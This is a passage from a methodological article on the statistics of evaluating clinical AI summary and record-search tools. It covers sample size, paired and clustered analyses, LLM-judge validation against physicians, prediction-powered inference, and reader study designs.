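The 12.99 corresponds to 95% power, and w is the effect size. By convention, a w of 0.5 is a large effect, roughly the gap between a model that is right 75% of the time and one that is right 25% of the time. A medium effect (w = 0.3) would have required 145 documents and a small one (w = 0.1) about 1,300.

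The leading models scored almost identically. The top three averaged 4.94, 4.93 and 4.92 out of 5 from a model judge that the team had calibrated against human experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, in first and second place, had the same score for completeness, and their totals over all 52 documents differed by one rating point on each of the other two criteria. The team chose Gemini, which also did best on an automatic measure of shared medical concepts. That was a reasonable way to pick a model, but 52 documents are too few to show that Gemini is better than Haiku. The planned test also compares counts, while the team ranked the models by average scores.

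Wang, Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *ClinTraceBench*, instead published the smallest difference that each part of their test could detect with 80% power. The test asks nine types of question about dialogues that a language model wrote from the records of 385 patients. Some of the figures are:

| Questions of this type | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|
| 1,500 | 5.1 points |
| 400 | 9.9 points |
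| 134 | 17.1 points |
| 53 | 27.2 points |

The type with 53 questions asks for the earlier findings that support a later diagnosis, which is the closest of the nine types to a radiologist's search. Wang and colleagues call it under-powered, which warns readers not to rely on small gaps there. The figures assume accuracy near 50%, the worst case, but no model scored above 28% on these questions, so somewhat smaller differences would be detectable. The calculation also treats several questions about one patient as independent, which makes the figures too optimistic, and ignores that all the models answered the same questions, which makes them too pessimistic.

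A pilot with a few cases can provide a rough value of ρ before a large study. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends using a pilot to estimate the variance from each source and then calculating which change to the design would reduce the error most. A model judge may also reduce the number of expert ratings needed, and *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives formulas for how many are still necessary.

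### Comparing tools on the same cases

Some queries are easy for every tool. If both tools work on the same queries, the evaluator can calculate the difference in precision for each query and average those differences, so that much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. Miller gives the standard error for this paired analysis:

SE of the paired difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

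Suppose two tools each answer 23 queries, and their average precisions each have a standard error of 0.031. If the tools answered different queries, the standard error of the difference would be 0.044. If they answered the same queries and their scores had a correlation of 0.6, it would be 0.028. Without pairing, the evaluator would need 2.5 times as many queries to get the smaller standard error.

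Miller calculates that a test needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference when r is 0.5. This figure seems to be wrong, because the variance in that example falls by half, not by a third. The corrected number is about 730.

For yes-or-no results, the paired comparison can be made with McNemar's test, which uses only the cases in which the tools differ. If tool A finds the key fact and tool B misses it in 12 of 53 cases, and the opposite happens in 4, the p-value is 0.08.

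To get an interval that accounts for both pairing and clustering, the evaluator can resample whole patients, a form of bootstrapping:

1. Draw as many patients as the study has, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the queries and both tools' sentences for each patient drawn.
3. Calculate the difference between the tools.
4. Repeat this about 2,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the differences.

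*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole test questions where a question has several paraphrases, because paraphrases of the same question are not independent.

However, resampling cannot make up for having very few patients. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the usual formula with 1.96 standard errors when a test has fewer than a few hundred data points, and reports that bootstrap intervals also perform poorly. If raters find no hallucinations in 30 summaries, the usual formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, and so does resampling, since every resample is clean. But a tool that hallucinates in 9.5% of its summaries would still have a 5% chance of producing 30 clean ones. Exact or Bayesian methods avoid this error. With only seven patients, a simple option is to calculate one difference per patient and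 use 2.45 standard errors instead of 1.96, as the t distribution requires. This makes the interval a quarter wider.

### Raters as a source of clustering

Ratings by the same person are clustered too. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, collected ratings of news summaries from 60 annotators and used them to simulate studies in which all the systems were equally good. A test at the 5% level should find a difference in 5% of such studies. When three annotators rated all 100 documents, standard tests found a difference in about 40%. Annotators prefer different systems, and with only three annotators, those preferences can look like a real difference in quality.

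A mixed model can separate these influences. For relevance judgments, where p is the chance that a rater calls a sentence relevant, it might be:

log(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + tool + patient + query + rater + rater's preference for the tool

The model estimates the tool effect, which is what the evaluator wants to know. It treats the patients, queries and raters as random samples from larger groups, so the uncertainty about the tool effect takes their variation into account. Steen and Markert used a version designed for ordered scales for their seven-point ratings. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, recommend this family of models for AI tests in general. They point out that the models also estimate how difficult each item is and where the variance comes from.

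A mixed model still needs enough raters. With three, it can barely estimate how much raters vary. With one, as was probably the case in the Boston ratings, it can't separate that rater's preferences from the quality of the tools. Adding cases doesn't solve this. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows a similar limit for model judges, where no number of extra items removes the error from disagreement among them. Steen and Markert found that, for the same number of ratings, a study had more power when each annotator rated different documents than when several rated the same ones. Evaluators still need some shared cases to measure agreement.

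### Cases that drop out

A confidence interval accounts only for random variation in which cases were sampled. It doesn't correct for excluding difficult cases by rule, as Ahsan and colleagues did when they dropped diagnoses with long lists of evidence.

Dropping the ratings on which experts disagree has a similar effect. *POET* (2026) describes a tool that suggests eligibility criteria for clinical trials. Two clinicians gave 200 ratings, and the researchers kept the 145 on which they agreed. A model judge matched the clinicians on 112 of those (77%). When two clinicians disagree, the judge can match at most one of them, so its average agreement with a single clinician over all 200 ratings was between 56% and 70%.

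Cases can also drop out for technical reasons. Wang and colleagues began with 400 patients and lost 15 whose dialogues failed the automatic checks. That loss is small, but in a set of 40 patients, a few failures among the longest records could change the result. Evaluators should report how many cases they started with, how many they removed at each step, and why.

McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, recommend taking consecutive cases, which brings in unclear presentations as well as textbook ones. For a record-search tool, this could mean taking every eligible emergency scan over two weeks. If raters may run out of time, they should rate the cases in random order, so that the finished ones are still a random sample of the set.

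Even a random sample, if small, will include few patients with any given rare condition. If 5% of patients have the condition, a sample of 40 will include two on average, and there is a 13% chance that it will include none. McKinney and colleagues also advise planning separate analyses by age, sex, race and ethnicity, because an average can hide poor results for one group. With 40 patients, such analyses are very imprecise. If a tool succeeds for six of the eight patients in a group, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 41% to 93%.

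Evaluators can deliberately include more patients from a small group. Wang and colleagues, for instance, chose 100 patients for each of four diseases. The plain average then no longer reflects the hospital's usual mix of patients, so evaluators should report each group separately or weight the groups by their real sizes.

### Using the same cases too often

Evaluators who test several prompts and report the best one's score on the same cases will overstate the tool's quality. Suppose an evaluator tries ten prompts on the same 30 cases, and each prompt has a true success rate of 60%. If the results of any two prompts have a correlation of 0.5, the best one will score about 70% on average. The ten extra points come from luck and will disappear with new patients.

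The simplest protection is to set some patients aside and use them only once, after the prompt is final. The split must be by patient, because two notes about one person often share whole paragraphs. Bayizere found a test split in which every row used a phrase that was also in the training data. The project's files had recorded this overlap from the start, but nobody had read the entry.

If there are too few cases to set any aside for testing, the evaluator can use cross-validation. The evaluator divides the patients into four groups, tunes the prompt on three and tests it on the fourth, then repeats this until each group has been the test group once. Zhang and colleagues did this when they trained smaller models on their 52 documents. For their main tool, though, they chose the model on the 52 documents and then had clinicians check its output on the same ones. Their error rate, 4% of 15,891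 events, may therefore slightly underestimate the rate on new documents.

Making many comparisons raises the chance of a false finding. Comparing three tools in pairs on six criteria takes 18 comparisons. If the tools are equally good and the comparisons are independent, there is a 60% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. The Holm method corrects for this by testing the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05/18, the next below 0.05/17, and so on until one fails. Wang and colleagues applied it to their 12 main comparisons, all of which stayed significant. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, applies it to every pair of models, including those the user might prefer not to report. In a small study, it is usually better to name one main comparison in advance and treat the others as exploratory.

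Private data make these problems harder to find. The Boston hospital's records were confidential, so McInerney and colleagues couldn't release them or quote examples. They repeated the training on the public MIMIC-III records, but all the expert marks and ratings were for the hospital's own patients. Other researchers can rebuild the tool but can't check the evaluation. Releasing a table of the judgments without any record text would help. Each row would cover one judgment and give codes for the patient, query and rater, along with the tool, the rank and the answer. Anyone could then calculate ρ and a paired interval, provided the hospital's privacy office approved the release.

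McKinney and colleagues warn that published test cases may have been in a model's training data, which would make its scores too high.

### What a small study can claim

A few dozen cases can show that a problem exists, since a single summary with an invented seizure proves that the tool can invent one. Small studies can also detect very large differences, show that a rating form works, and provide the estimates needed to plan a bigger study. They usually can't rank similar tools, prove that an error is rare, or show that two tools are equally good.

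| Result | Too strong | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| No hallucinations in 30 summaries | The tool does not hallucinate. | We found no hallucinations in 30 summaries. The true rate could still be almost 10%. |
| Tool A scores 4.94 and tool B 4.93 on 52 documents | Tool A is the best. | A and B had nearly the same scores, and we chose A. |
| No significant difference between two tools | The tools are equally good. | The study was too small to show which tool is better. |
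| Three missed findings in 40 cases | The tool misses findings in 7.5% of patients. | The tool missed findings in 3 of our 40 cases, which we describe below. |

To claim that two tools are equally good, the evaluator has to decide in advance how large a difference would matter. If the limit is 5 points, the whole interval for the difference must lie between −5 and +5. For tools with precisions like those in Boston, this would take more than 1,000 independent judgments per tool.

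The wording of a conclusion should also match how the evaluator chose the cases. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the HealthBench test, used 80 cases selected from 300 candidates. According to its limitations section, the 80 are not a probability sample, so they should not be used to estimate proportions across medicine. Zhang and colleagues describe a difference between the models they trained as reliable only when its interval excludes zero, and call other rankings "suggestive rather than established".

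A careful report of the Boston ratings might read: "A radiologist judged 18.6% of the trained tool's sentences relevant, compared with 17.3% for word matching. The difference was 1.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about −7 to +10, assuming a correlation of 0.1 between sentences for the same query. The ratings cover 23 queries about seven patients at one hospital and do not show which tool is better."

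## Extending expert judgment with model judges

Experts can rarely rate more than a few dozen cases, which is too few to rank similar tools. A model judge, a language model that scores another model's output, can rate thousands. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, tested one that took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about ten minutes for physicians, and cost about five cents per summary. A judge's scores are only useful if they are close to experts' scores, so evaluators first have to compare the two on the same cases.

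### Building and checking a judge

1. Write the criteria and leave out any that depend on taste. The team behind *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge* dropped "satisfaction" because it could not explain to a model what the word meant.
2. Draw a random sample of the tool's output and have at least two experts score each item independently.
3. Give the model the same criteria and the same material, including the notes, and have it score the same sample.
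4. Use a small part of the sample to adjust the prompt, and measure agreement only on the rest.
5. For each criterion, compare the judge's agreement with the experts to the experts' agreement with each other.
6. Use the judge on the remaining output only for the criteria that pass, and repeat the check when the tool or the judge changes.

Step 5 is easy to get wrong. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) introduced MedQADE, a set of 3,800 German exam-style questions, each with answers from five language models. Ten physicians marked the answers to 200 of the questions as correct or incorrect, and pairs of physicians had a mean kappa of 0.61. The best of nine model judges, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.69 with the physicians' majority vote, and the other eight had kappas between 0.33 and 0.62. The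 0.69 isn't directly comparable with the 0.61, because a majority vote is less noisy than one physician's ratings. Each physician's kappa with the majority of the other nine averaged 0.71, so the best judge was about as good as a typical physician on the panel.

### Breaking a judgment into small checks

An early judge for record search came from Ahsan and colleagues, who wanted to test their tools on more cases than three radiologists could read. Suppose a tool reports that a patient is at risk of bleeding inside the skull because of high blood pressure, gout and a low platelet count. The judge works in three steps:

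1. It extracts each risk factor from the statement.
2. It checks whether each one is in the patient's note.
3. It checks whether each one that is in the note really is a risk factor for the suspected diagnosis. Gout should fail here.

The judge answers yes or no, while the radiologists had used five levels of relevance. To compare them, the team counted everything from "weak correlation" upward as relevant. It then correlated the judge's average relevance for each pair of patient and diagnosis with the radiologists' average:

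| Output judged | Correlation, MIMIC-III | Correlation, Brigham |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Search method | 0.41 | 0.68 |

Each correlation comes from only eight patient-diagnosis pairs. The 95% interval for the correlation of 0.38 runs from about −0.4 to +0.9, so the judge may have been useless or excellent on those records. Even the interval for 0.92 extends down to about 0.6.

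One mistake can greatly change such a result. For one diagnosis at Brigham, the judge wrongly accepted a risk factor that Flan-T5 had returned many times because it appeared in many notes. Excluding that diagnosis raised the correlation from 0.38 to 0.82. The higher figure is not a sound estimate of the judge's accuracy, because the team excluded the diagnosis after seeing its effect. Grouping repeated statements before scoring would have made the mistake matter less.

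The percentages and counts that Ahsan and colleagues published imply that the judge caught 14 of 18 hallucinated statements. That rate is promising, but with 18 examples the 95% interval runs from about 55% to 91%.

The team then had the judge score 150 new pairs of patient and diagnosis. The judge ranked the three tools in the same order as the radiologists had, but with larger gaps. Mistral-Instruct's share of useful evidence was 25 and 31 percentage points above the search method's on the two sets of records, compared with 13 and 19 points in the radiologists' ratings. The larger gaps may come from the new cases or from the judge, which was Mistral-Instruct itself. The judge also agreed less with the radiologists about individual risk factors from the search method, whose long copied sentences made the risk factors hard to extract.

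All three steps start from what the tool returned, so this judge can't find omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether other judges can in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They built 500 pairs of notes about medical consultations, identical except that one note in each pair had a fact missing or a false or altered statement. They measured how often each of eight judge designs gave the flawed note the lower score, where 0.5 is chance. The results were 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered statements but 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Rewording the prompt, taking votes and optimizing the prompt automatically did not make the judges usable for finding omissions.

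Fox and colleagues suggest that the question "is anything missing?" gives a model no text to check. Having a model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped. With a separate check for each fact, this method flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete notes. A single prompt with the same instructions flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively. Both versions still missed most of the notes with omissions.

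A record of several hundred notes is far longer than one consultation, and a model's list of its facts would include many that no radiologist needs. It is safer for an annotator to list the important facts for each query. The judge then only has to check whether the summary includes each one, which is how fact recall works.

### Scoring on a scale

Model judges can also fill in the same form as the raters. Croxford and colleagues gave theirs the patient's notes, the summary, the intended reader's specialty and the PDSQI-9 rating form, which physicians had already used on the same summaries. They developed the prompts on 160 summaries and tested them on 40. The best judge was OpenAI's GPT-o3-mini with five scored examples in its prompt, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) between the median of its seven runs and the physicians' median was 0.818.

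This figure describes the reliability of the average of the judge's and physicians' scores. The standard conversion gives an agreement of 0.69 between the two sets of scores, close to the Krippendorff's alpha of 0.677 that the team also reported. The published interval, 0.772 to 0.854, is about as wide as one would expect from 320 independent scores (40 summaries times the eight attributes rated on a five-point scale). The calculation therefore probably pooled all the attributes, and it doesn't show whether the judge rates usefulness as well as it checks citations. As in the original PDSQI-9 study, the deliberately flawed summaries made agreement easier.

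The type of ICC used is also unaffected by a constant difference in strictness between raters. GPT-o3-mini's scores usually matched the physicians' or were one point higher. A hospital that required an average score of 4 out of 5 from the model could therefore approve a tool that its own physicians would have scored below 4.

Adding more judges did not solve this. Croxford and colleagues also had several copies of GPT-o3-mini discuss each summary before a final copy decided. The errors were more evenly split between too high and too low, but the ICC fell to 0.768. In one example, two copies gave a summary 5 for organization and the group settled on 5, although the physicians' median was 3 and the same model working alone had also given it 3.

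The Moscow team tested how the scale and the prompt affect a judge. Six openly available models scored the 180 summaries that radiologists had rated, using scales of 4, 5, 7 and 10 points. The team measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is easy to misread. For two sets of ratings, W is related to Spearman's rho as follows:

W = (1 + rho) / 2

A W of 0.5 therefore means that the two sets are unrelated. The significance marks in the published tables fit a calculation with two sets of ratings for 180 summaries. These are the results for Mistral-Small, which had the best overall agreement, on the five-point scale:

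| Criterion | W | Equivalent rho |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Completeness | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Coherence and structure | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Grammar and terminology | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Redundancy | 0.57 | 0.14 |

The judge's agreement with the radiologists on relevance and completeness was moderate at best, with a rho of about 0.5, though the team described it as moderate to high. The judge's redundancy scores barely correlated with the radiologists' scores.

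The size of the scale made little difference to Mistral-Small's overall W, which was between 0.62 and 0.66 on all four scales, each with an uncertainty of about ±0.07. Single scores were less stable. The judge rated one summary's completeness 3 out of 4, 4 out of 5, 6 out of 7 and 4 out of 10, while listing the same faults each time.

Describing every point on the scale did not help either. All six judges agreed best with the radiologists when the prompt described only the two ends of the scale, although two did equally well with no description. The radiologists whom Vasilev and colleagues surveyed mostly preferred to have every point described, so a rating form that suits people may not make the best prompt for a model. The differences in W were again small, at 0.05 or less overall.

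Agreement on hallucinations was poor, with W between 0.37 and 0.55. One judge missed an invented history of alcohol abuse, and a judge once reported that an X-ray was missing from the record when it was there. The team advises against using judges to look for hallucinations. However, the W values may understate agreement because the scoring of this item was ambiguous. If the radiologists and the judges read the scale in opposite directions, W would fall below 0.5 even when they agreed about the hallucinations.

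### Agreement differs by criterion

One overall agreement figure can hide criteria on which a judge fails. For BRIE, Cahoon and colleagues report agreement separately for each task. Two annotators checked whether facts in 50 responses matched the reference answers, and two physicians compared 50 pairs of responses. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, did both tasks. The table shows Cohen's kappa:

| Judgment | Judge and expert 1 | Judge and expert 2 | The two experts |
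|---|---|---|---|
| Fact recall | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Fact precision | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Which response is more complete | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Which response is more relevant | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Which response is more concise | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.71 |

The judge can replace an annotator for fact precision and can nearly do so for fact recall. It is a poor substitute on conciseness, where the physicians agreed with each other much more than with the judge. On relevance, the judge agreed with one physician hardly more than by chance, but the two physicians also agreed so little that matching them would not prove much. Cahoon and colleagues consider the judge's agreement on completeness and relevance comparable to that between physicians. The figures support this for completeness but hardly for relevance.

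Tuning a judge prompt separately for each criterion can improve some scores and leave others unusable. In *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), six physicians used a 0–3 scale to score AI-written second opinions on difficult published cases. A program then searched for the best judge prompt for each criterion. On cases the program had not used, the average distance between judge and physician scores fell from 1.22 to 0.63 points for factual accuracy and from 0.89 to 0.50 for the treatment plan. It rose slightly for safety, from 1.00 to 1.07, and stayed at 1.67 for the quality of the final conclusion. Giving every conclusion a score of 1.5 would produce a smaller error, at most 1.5 points, although the published errors include a penalty, probably for calls that returned no score.

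Bokov and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Williams and colleagues in which the best of five model judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria. Combining the judges into a jury helped only a little.

### Judges that score their own model's output

Philipp and colleagues had five of their nine judge models score answers those models had written. Four of the five marked their own answers correct 8 to 16 percentage points more often than judges from other model families did. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, marked its own answers correct 4 points less often. In five of six cases, a judge also marked answers from another model in its own family correct more often, by 4 to 12 points. Some of this may not be favoritism, because a model that gives a wrong answer is likely to accept the same answer when judging it, but the effect on a ranking is the same.

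Croxford and colleagues found no sign of this problem. Their judges agreed with the physicians equally well whichever model had written the summary, and GPT-4o scored its own summaries more strictly than another judge did. Evaluators therefore can't predict the size or direction of the bias and correct for it in advance. The simplest protection is a judge from a company that makes none of the tools in the comparison. Bokov and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B as both the judge and one of eight candidates. It came second for final report quality, which they warn may reflect self-preference.

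Model judges also seldom abstain. In the MedQADE study, physicians could abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer, and the typical physician did so for 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine judges abstained on about 0.5% of answers or fewer, and the two that agreed best with the physicians never abstained. An evaluator therefore can't rely on a judge's abstentions to identify doubtful cases for expert review. One alternative is to run each case twice and send it to an expert when the answers differ. Cahoon and colleagues used a similar method for pairs of responses, running each comparison in both orders and counting it as a tie if the winner changed.

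### Validating a question generator once

Experts can also check a program that writes test questions, so that they don't have to check every new test. Cahoon and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract dated facts from each patient's notes and write questions with reference answers. Nineteen clinicians took part in the validation, which was meant to happen only once. In the main review, 15 physicians checked 675 questions, with two physicians per question and access to the whole record. They judged 83.7% of the questions clinically relevant and 89.8% of the answers complete, but only 73.3% of the questions natural-sounding. After this review, 508 questions remained.

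The team then used the generator to produce 1,000 new questions from 2026 admissions, which no clinician reviewed. One model's average fact recall was 0.70 on the new questions and 0.73 on the reviewed ones, and it had trouble with the same kinds of questions in both sets. Cahoon and colleagues conclude that hospitals can renew the benchmark without more clinician time.

Similar scores are weak evidence that the new questions are equally good. The same model also scored 0.73 on the original 675 questions, a quarter of which the physicians rejected in their review, so average recall changes little when bad questions are included. The new records also came from the same hospital system. Having a clinician review 50 random questions from each new batch would be an easy safeguard, since it would estimate the share of relevant questions to within about 10 percentage points.

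### Combining a few expert scores with many judge scores

Even a judge that passes these checks will be too lenient or too strict on some criteria. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects for this with a small set of expert scores:

estimate = mean judge score on the large set + mean of (expert score − judge score) on the small set

Suppose a tool has written 500 summaries. Experts rate a random 40 of them for usefulness from 1 to 5, and a judge rates all 500. The judge's mean is 4.10 on the 460 summaries that the experts did not rate. On the other 40, the judge's mean is 4.20 and the experts' is 3.70, a gap of −0.50. The estimated mean that the experts would have given is 4.10 − 0.50 = 3.60.

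The standard error combines the uncertainty from both sets:

SE = √(variance of judge scores / 460 + variance of the gaps / 40)

If the standard deviation is 1.0 for the experts' scores and 0.8 for the judge's, and their correlation is 0.8, the variance of the gaps between them is 1.0² + 0.8² − 2 × 0.8 × 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.36. The standard error is then √(0.64/460 + 0.36/40) = 0.10. With the 40 expert scores alone, it would be 0.16, and matching the precision achieved with the judge would take about 96 expert scores.

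With a poor judge, the gaps vary so much that the correction adds more noise than the large set removes. A later version of the method, PPI++, multiplies the judge's scores by a weight that gets smaller as the judge gets worse. A judge whose scores are unrelated to the experts' gets a weight of zero, which leaves only the experts' mean. For the same 500 summaries:

| Correlation between judge and experts | Value of the 40 expert ratings, plain method | Value with the best weight |
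|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 38 | 47 |
| 0.6 | 54 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 96 | 97 |
| 0.9 | 156 | 157 |

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests using a judge this way only if the squared correlation is at least 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63), and considers a judge too poor to use if it is below 0.2 (a correlation of about 0.45). The best Moscow result, a rho of 0.52 for relevance, falls between these limits.

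Expert ratings can be so noisy that no judge can reach the limit. For example, the ceiling is 0.59 for a single physician's PDSQI-9 usefulness scores. In such cases, adding a second or third expert may help more than using a better judge.

One condition that matters for record-search tools is that the expert-rated cases must be a random sample of the cases the judge scores. Ahsan and colleagues could not have used the formula in their study as it stood, because a radiologist chose the diagnoses in the small set and an automatic rule chose those in the large one. The small set also left out diagnoses with long lists of evidence.

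Second, every tool needs its own correction. Suppose the judge's mean is 4.10 for tool A and 3.90 for tool B, but experts score A 0.50 lower than the judge on average and B only 0.10 lower. The corrected means are then 3.60 and 3.80, which puts B ahead. A significance test on the judge's raw scores would probably have favored A, and more judge scores would only have made the wrong answer look more certain. In Arawjo's simulations, for many agreement measures, the risk of such false findings was highest when judge and experts agreed almost perfectly, probably because a small constant bias is easier to detect when there is little other noise. The correction is therefore needed even when kappa is high.

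Researchers have begun to use the method to evaluate AI systems. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses it to rank language models when earlier human votes determine which two models people compare next. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses it to evaluate rankings, and *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) draws on it to study the cost of evaluation. None of the three is about patient records. Arawjo's free software, evalstats, calculates corrected intervals and tests from a spreadsheet of scores, so a hospital could try the method without writing its own code.

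### When the expert set is too small to check a judge

A judge that seems good on a few cases may be poor. If the correlation between judge and experts in a sample is 0.60, the 95% interval depends on the number of independent cases:

| Cases that experts scored | 95% interval for the correlation |
|---|---|
| 8 | −0.18 to 0.92 |
| 15 | 0.13 to 0.85 |
| 30 | 0.31 to 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.39 to 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.46 to 0.71 |
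| 200 | 0.50 to 0.68 |

With 50 cases, the true correlation could be low enough that Arawjo would discard the judge, or well above the level at which the judge becomes worthwhile. It takes about 100 cases to rule out the possibility that the judge is too poor to use. Several summaries of the same patient's record provide less information than the same number from different patients. Evalstats reports no statistics with fewer than 15 expert labels. Arawjo chose that minimum partly because the method is unreliable with very few labels, so 15 is not a target.

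A judge may also be checked on fewer cases than the study planned. Bokov and colleagues set aside 30 cases to test their judge prompts. But the published errors are all averages over three runs, and their values fit only six or nine ratings per criterion, presumably because few of the 30 cases had usable ratings. If so, the drop in error from 0.89 to 0.50 for the treatment plan could be partly luck.

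Evaluators need special samples to test a judge on rare errors. If 5% of summaries contain a hallucination, 100 random summaries will include about five, which is too few to measure how often the judge catches them. Evaluators can add known errors to correct summaries, but an expert must check the edits. Fox and colleagues made 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact from a note, and only 71 of the edited notes passed their checks. In many of the others, the fact still appeared somewhere in the note.

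An evaluator who has 30 expert-rated cases and can't get more should report the experts' scores and leave the model judge out of the main result. Thirty cases can still be enough to reject a judge. A judge needs no further testing if it misses an invented seizure that both radiologists caught, or if it gives nearly every summary a 5 while the radiologists' scores range from 2 to 5.

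## Testing whether a well-rated summary helps in practice

A hospital might buy a summary tool because specialists like its summaries, because the summaries help them work better, or because patients fare better as a result. Ratings and preferences are evidence only that specialists like the summaries. To test whether the summaries improve specialists' work, evaluators have to measure that work with and without them, and they have to track patients' outcomes to test whether patients fare better.

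### What studies of AI-written histories have measured

Recent studies of AI-written histories for radiologists have mostly tested the first claim. AuntMinnie's *Can LLMs help improve oncologic imaging interpretation* reports on a 2025 study in which Bhayana's team had GPT-4 write histories for 200 cancer patients who had CT scans. Radiologists preferred GPT-4's history for interpreting the scan in 89% of cases and the ordering doctor's in 5%, but had no significant preference when choosing the scanning protocol. They also expected GPT-4's version to allow a more complete interpretation in 86% of cases. These were predictions, and the published results do not compare scans read with each history. Even so, RSNA's *LLMs Improve Clinical Histories for Radiologists* credits such histories with "enhancing radiologists' interpretative accuracy".

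The radiologists in the study by Serapio and colleagues also ranked the different histories for each of 241 exams by usefulness. They ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet's version first for interpretation in 44.6% of evaluations. According to AuntMinnie's *Can LLMs fill the communication gap with referring clinicians?*, the accompanying editorial left effects on workflow, protocol selection and diagnosis to future research.

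Lyo and colleagues measured the length and readability of histories that GPT-4o wrote for 30 imaging studies. GPT-4o condensed the source text from an average of 2,021 words to about 125, a 93.8% reduction. The team had expected the histories to be easier to read than the source text, but standard readability formulas rated them harder. They took this as a sign that the technical content had survived. They left time savings and diagnostic accuracy to later studies.

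Surveys of users have a similar limit. Holmes, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *The Daily Dose*, evaluated a tool that emails radiation oncology staff at the Mayo Clinic a summary of each patient they will see that day. Of the 110 people surveyed, 55 replied. About 27% thought the tool saved at least ten minutes a day, and 22% thought it saved none. The team estimated a total saving of about 560 minutes a day. Given the survey's answer categories, that total is possible only if the seven people who chose "more than 20 minutes" saved about 46 minutes each, and computer logs would have been better evidence of the time saved.

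### Reading cases with and without the summary

To test directly whether a summary helps in practice, a reader study has radiologists interpret cases with and without it. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI*, six radiologists made diagnoses from 500 written reports of brain MRI findings, then repeated the task at least six weeks later with a language model's suggestions. The break made it harder to remember individual cases, but because everyone used the AI in the second session, some of any improvement could have come from practice.

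A crossed design avoids this problem:

| Radiologists | Session 1 | Session 2, some weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Cases 1–20 with the summary, 21–40 without | Cases 1–20 without, 21–40 with |
| Group 2 | Cases 1–20 without the summary, 21–40 with | Cases 1–20 with, 21–40 without |

Practice and case difficulty then affect both conditions equally. If there is no time for a second session, the evaluator can stop after the first, and each radiologist will have read every case once. *Boosting LLM-assisted diagnosis* balanced its cases in a similar way to compare three methods of looking up possible diagnoses. Each reader assessed three sets of ten brain MRI cases, and the same number of readers assessed each set with each method.

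The radiologists without the summary should still have the ordering doctor's indication and access to the record, as they do now. The cases should include many in which the history could change the interpretation, because a summary can't improve a diagnosis that is obvious from the scan.

The main things to measure are:

- **Diagnosis:** Radiologists list up to three possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, and the evaluator compares them with the biopsy result or later records.
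- **Time:** Software records the time from opening the case to signing the report, including any time spent checking the summary against the notes.
- **Confidence:** Radiologists rate their confidence before learning the answer. Greater confidence is harmful if the diagnosis is wrong.
- **Errors caught:** The evaluator puts a few known errors, such as the invented seizure, into the summaries and counts how many the radiologists notice.

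Speed and accuracy need separate measurements. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, both radiologists read more slowly with AI, with median times rising from 107 to 122 seconds and from 89 to 103 seconds. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* reports faster reading with no gain in accuracy. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), three radiologists wrote reports on 20 chest CT scans faster when they started from simulated AI drafts. Their accuracy did not suffer, though a study of that size could easily miss a moderate loss. The AI in these three studies analyzed images or drafted reports, so the results may not apply to record summaries.

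### Omissions that clinicians caught in the CARE study

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, measured how many omissions clinicians caught. CARE is software that checks an AI-written summary by highlighting source sentences that seem important but are missing from the summary, and summary sentences that the source does not seem to support.

Three clinicians each reviewed 25 documents, with the highlights switched on for a random selection. They marked important content that was missing from each summary and then edited it. Because they had the summary in both conditions, the study tested the highlights, not the value of having a summary. The table shows the share of omissions found:

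| Clinician | Clinician alone, highlights off | Clinician alone, highlights on | Clinician or software, highlights on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 71% | 84% |
| 2 | 63% | 76% | 84% |
| 3 | 20% | 33% | 68% |
| All | 50.4% | 60.3% | 79.0% |

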